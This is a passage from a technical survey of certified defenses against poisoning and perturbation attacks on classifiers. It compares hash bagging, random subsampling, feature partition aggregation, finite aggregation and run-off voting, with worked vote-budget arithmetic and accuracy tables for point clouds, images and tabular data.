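| 15% | 0% | 58.9% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 0% | 52.0% | 82.5% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 79.4% |

As in the frozen-seed test, the first two columns show that random subsets give a useful probabilistic certificate at attack sizes where the deterministic one fails. Chen and colleagues rank the probabilistic certificate last overall, but on this dataset it is weaker only at the smallest attack size.

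The deterministic certificate fails because some examples appear in many subsets by chance. The Bank dataset has 35,211 training examples, and each of the 20 subsets contains 5% of them. Each example is in one subset on average, but a binomial calculation suggests that a few will be in six or seven. Two such examples can influence more than half of the classifiers. This agrees with the measured certified accuracy, which with random subsets was 32.3% for an attack of size one and zero for size two, compared with 77.9% and 74.0% with hashed subsets.

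The comparison may slightly favour hashing, because the certificate for random subsets covers modifications, which count twice in hash bagging. But hashing still does clearly better at twice the attack size. On CIFAR-10, for example, hashed subsets certified 58.6% at an attack size of 10%, while random subsets certified 26.2% at 5%.

### One partition or two

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the subsets fill exactly one partition, so these gains come from avoiding overlap. On Bank, a second hash function raises the number of classifiers from 20 to 40, and an inserted example then changes two votes instead of one.

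| Inserted examples | One hash function, 20 classifiers | Two hash functions, 40 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 38.2% | 37.2% |

The second function helps against one or two insertions but hurts against three or more. On a dataset of electricity prices, the two versions never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points over the same range. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two versions are about equally robust because the attacker can affect the same share of the votes in both.

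They also found that robustness peaks when the subsets fill one partition, then falls slightly as more are added. Incomplete partitions probably cause part of this fall. If a defender with 100 subsets adds ten from a second hash function, one inserted example can affect two of the 110 votes, which raises its share from 1% to 1.8%. Completing the second partition brings the share back to 1%, or two votes of 200. A defender who uses several hash functions should complete every partition.

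### Several hash functions on a point cloud

Hash bagging carries over to point clouds directly, and one trained base classifier can label all the parts. The figures here are arithmetic from the partition theorem, not published measurements. With h hash functions and m parts per function, there are h·m votes, and one added point touches h of them. PointCert's budget formula therefore gains a factor of h in the denominator:

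r = ⌊(V_A − max(V_i + b_i)) / (2τh)⌋.

If the vote shares stay the same, the lead also grows by a factor of h, so the factors cancel.

For example, a single partition with 400 parts and a vote of 280 to 80 certifies up to 99 additions or 49 modifications when the runner-up wins ties. Five hash functions give 2,000 parts and a vote of 1,400 to 400, for an effective lead of 999 votes. Each addition can reduce that lead by 10 votes and each modification by 20, so the budgets are still 99 and 49. The overlap does not recover random subsampling's advantage, because an attacker may still control the vote of any part that gains or loses a point.

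Using more hash functions makes the result depend less on how any one hash splits the cloud. In the 70-to-20 example, the vote gap from one partition has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. With five partitions, this falls to about 1.8 points if the parts vote roughly independently. The difference matters most for close votes. If the true shares are 52.5% and 47.5%, the wrong label wins a single 400-part partition about one time in six. With 25 partitions it almost never wins, but the defender must run the classifier 10,000 times, as many as PointGuard requires.

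Using several hash functions would also make attacks harder in practice. With five partitions, an added point has its full effect only if it misleads the base classifier on five different subsets from the same position, rather than on one. The certificate does not account for this added difficulty.

### Disjoint features instead of random ones

Hammoudeh and Lowd also chose disjoint sets for their defense, feature partition aggregation, which works on both images and tables. For a table, each classifier receives a different group of columns, so a corrupted column affects only one vote. Because the classifiers also train on separate columns, the certificate covers an attacker who corrupts the same column in every training example.

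They compared it with random ablation on images and two tabular datasets. Predictions must be within 3°C of the true temperature for the Weather dataset and within 15% of the true house price for Ames. The table shows the median certified number of changed pixels or columns and the average time to certify one prediction.

| Dataset | Disjoint sets | Random ablation | Time, disjoint sets | Time, random ablation |
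|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 10 | 7.3 ms | 5.4 s |
| MNIST | 12 | 10 | 2.9 ms | 0.68 s |
| Weather | 4 | 1 | 0.10 ms | 0.31 s |
| Ames | 3 | 1 | 0.35 ms | 0.38 s |

Prediction with disjoint sets is between 235 and about 3,100 times faster here than with ablation, largely because ablation labels 100,000 blanked inputs per prediction, while the disjoint version needs only one pass per set. Ablation would be faster with fewer draws, but its certificates would be smaller. Ablation can be faster to train because it needs only one network. At these settings, the disjoint version took about ten times as long to train on the image datasets.

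On Weather, ablation keeps 45 of the 128 columns in each input. At that size, even a unanimous vote can certify only one changed column, so the median of 1 is also the maximum. PointGuard had the same kind of limit at k = 256, but Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned ablation for the best median. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method used decision trees on both tables, while ablation used linear models because blanked inputs don't suit trees. The disjoint version also had higher medians with linear models, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole difference.

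### Random ablation on point clouds

The ablation defense that came close to PointGuard's certified accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests was adapted from a version by Jia and co-authors, which certifies that a label stays among an image classifier's top few predictions. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the top label only, kept a random set of points and moved all the others to one special value.

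The certificate covers only modifications, because the input must always have the same number of points. With PointNet, the result should be close to PointGuard's. All the blanked points have identical values, so after max pooling they have the same effect as one extra point, and the network receives nearly the same information as under random subsampling. But if the program processes every blanked point, a pass takes as much computation as one over the whole cloud.

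A defense that selects subsets at random can be made deterministic if the attacker is limited to a small area. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an image defense, (de)randomized smoothing, which assumes that the attacker changes a single patch of known shape. There are then few enough overlapping views of the image that a classifier can label all of them instead of a random sample. The method certified 57.7% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5-by-5 square, compared with 41.0% for feature partition aggregation. Against 24-pixel rectangles, its certified accuracy ranged from zero to 72.7%, depending on the shape. The method would not protect a point cloud from an attacker who can place points anywhere.

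### Limiting which votes a point can reach together

Hash bagging allows any combination of one part per hash function. Finite aggregation, another defense against poisoned training data, restricts these combinations. A hash assigns every item to one of many small groups, and a fixed list then assigns each group to several subsets. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted finite aggregation to overlapping sets of pixels.

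A defender could hash a cloud of 10,000 points into 10,000 groups, with one point per group on average. A fixed list would assign each group to 25 of 10,000 sub-clouds, so that each sub-cloud contained 25 groups. An added point joins one group and therefore enters 25 sub-clouds. The attacker can choose which of the 10,000 groups the point joins but can't create a new combination of sub-clouds.

The certificate uses how each sub-cloud voted as well as the vote totals. For every rival label, it scores each group by the most that an attacker who controls the group could reduce the winner's lead. A sub-cloud adds two to the score if it voted for the winner, one if it voted for a third label, and nothing if it already voted for the rival. The label is safe against r added points if, for every rival, the r largest scores add up to no more than the winner's lead, after allowing for ties.

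The gain would be small. With a 70-to-20 vote and votes scattered independently across the groups, the highest scores average about 47 out of a possible 50, which gives a budget of about 106 additions or 53 modifications. An ordinary partition certifies 99 additions or 49 modifications, and random subsampling with the same number of passes certifies about 152 or 103. These figures again come from arithmetic. The true budget of the overlapping scheme could be somewhat larger because the scores count a sub-cloud twice if it contains two attacked groups. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

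Hammoudeh and Lowd also measured small gains. On CIFAR-10, they compared overlapping sets with random disjoint sets of the same size, about a twenty-fifth of the image.

| Changed pixels | Random disjoint sets | Overlapping sets | Regularly spaced disjoint sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| 12 | 14.2% | 12.7% | 25.0% |

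The overlapping version needed 40 times as many networks for a gain of at most 3.5 percentage points, and it did worse at 12 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute that loss to double counting in the certificate. With sets of about nine pixels, the gain never exceeded 0.6 points. On Weather, overlap reduced the variation between random splits by up to two thirds. Using several hash functions on a point cloud should have the same main benefit. Regular spacing raised accuracy more than overlap did, without extra computation, so a hash that spreads each part evenly over an object's surface may be more promising than adding hash functions.

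### A second round of voting

When a classifier votes for neither of the top two labels, a plain vote ignores which of the two it scored higher. *Run-Off Election* (2023), a defense against poisoned training data, introduced the run-off that Hammoudeh and Lowd use. The second round reuses the classifiers' scores from the first, so it needs no further passes or training.

An attacker can defeat a run-off in two ways. One is to make a rival win the second round, which may first require getting that rival into the top two. The other is to push the winner out of the top two, which requires two other labels to overtake it. The certified budget is the smaller of the limits for these two attacks.

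The method would carry over to PointCert, since an attacker who reaches a part controls at most that part's vote and scores. Suppose 400 parts cast 180 votes for "chair", 100 for "desk" and 20 for each of six other labels. If "desk" wins ties, the plain vote certifies 39 added points or 19 modified ones. If the 120 parts that voted for other labels prefer "chair" to "desk" by 84 to 36, "chair" wins the second round by 264 to 136, a margin that withstands 63 added or 31 modified points. Pushing "chair" out of the top two would take about 80 additions, so these are also the budgets for the whole run-off, provided that "chair" would beat every other label by at least as much in a second round.

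The run-off doesn't help if only two labels receive votes, and it depends on the losing classifiers' scores being informative. *Run-Off Election* reports that clean accuracy may fall slightly, but robustness to larger attacks improves significantly. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests with 180 sets of pixels, the run-off raised certified accuracy at 24 changed pixels from 38.5% to 41.6%.

On ModelNet40, losing votes can be spread over many labels, which would suit a run-off. But PointCert uses a plain vote, as does the later method in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, whose subsets overlap. Trying a run-off with PointCert would only require saving the scores that its base classifier already computes.
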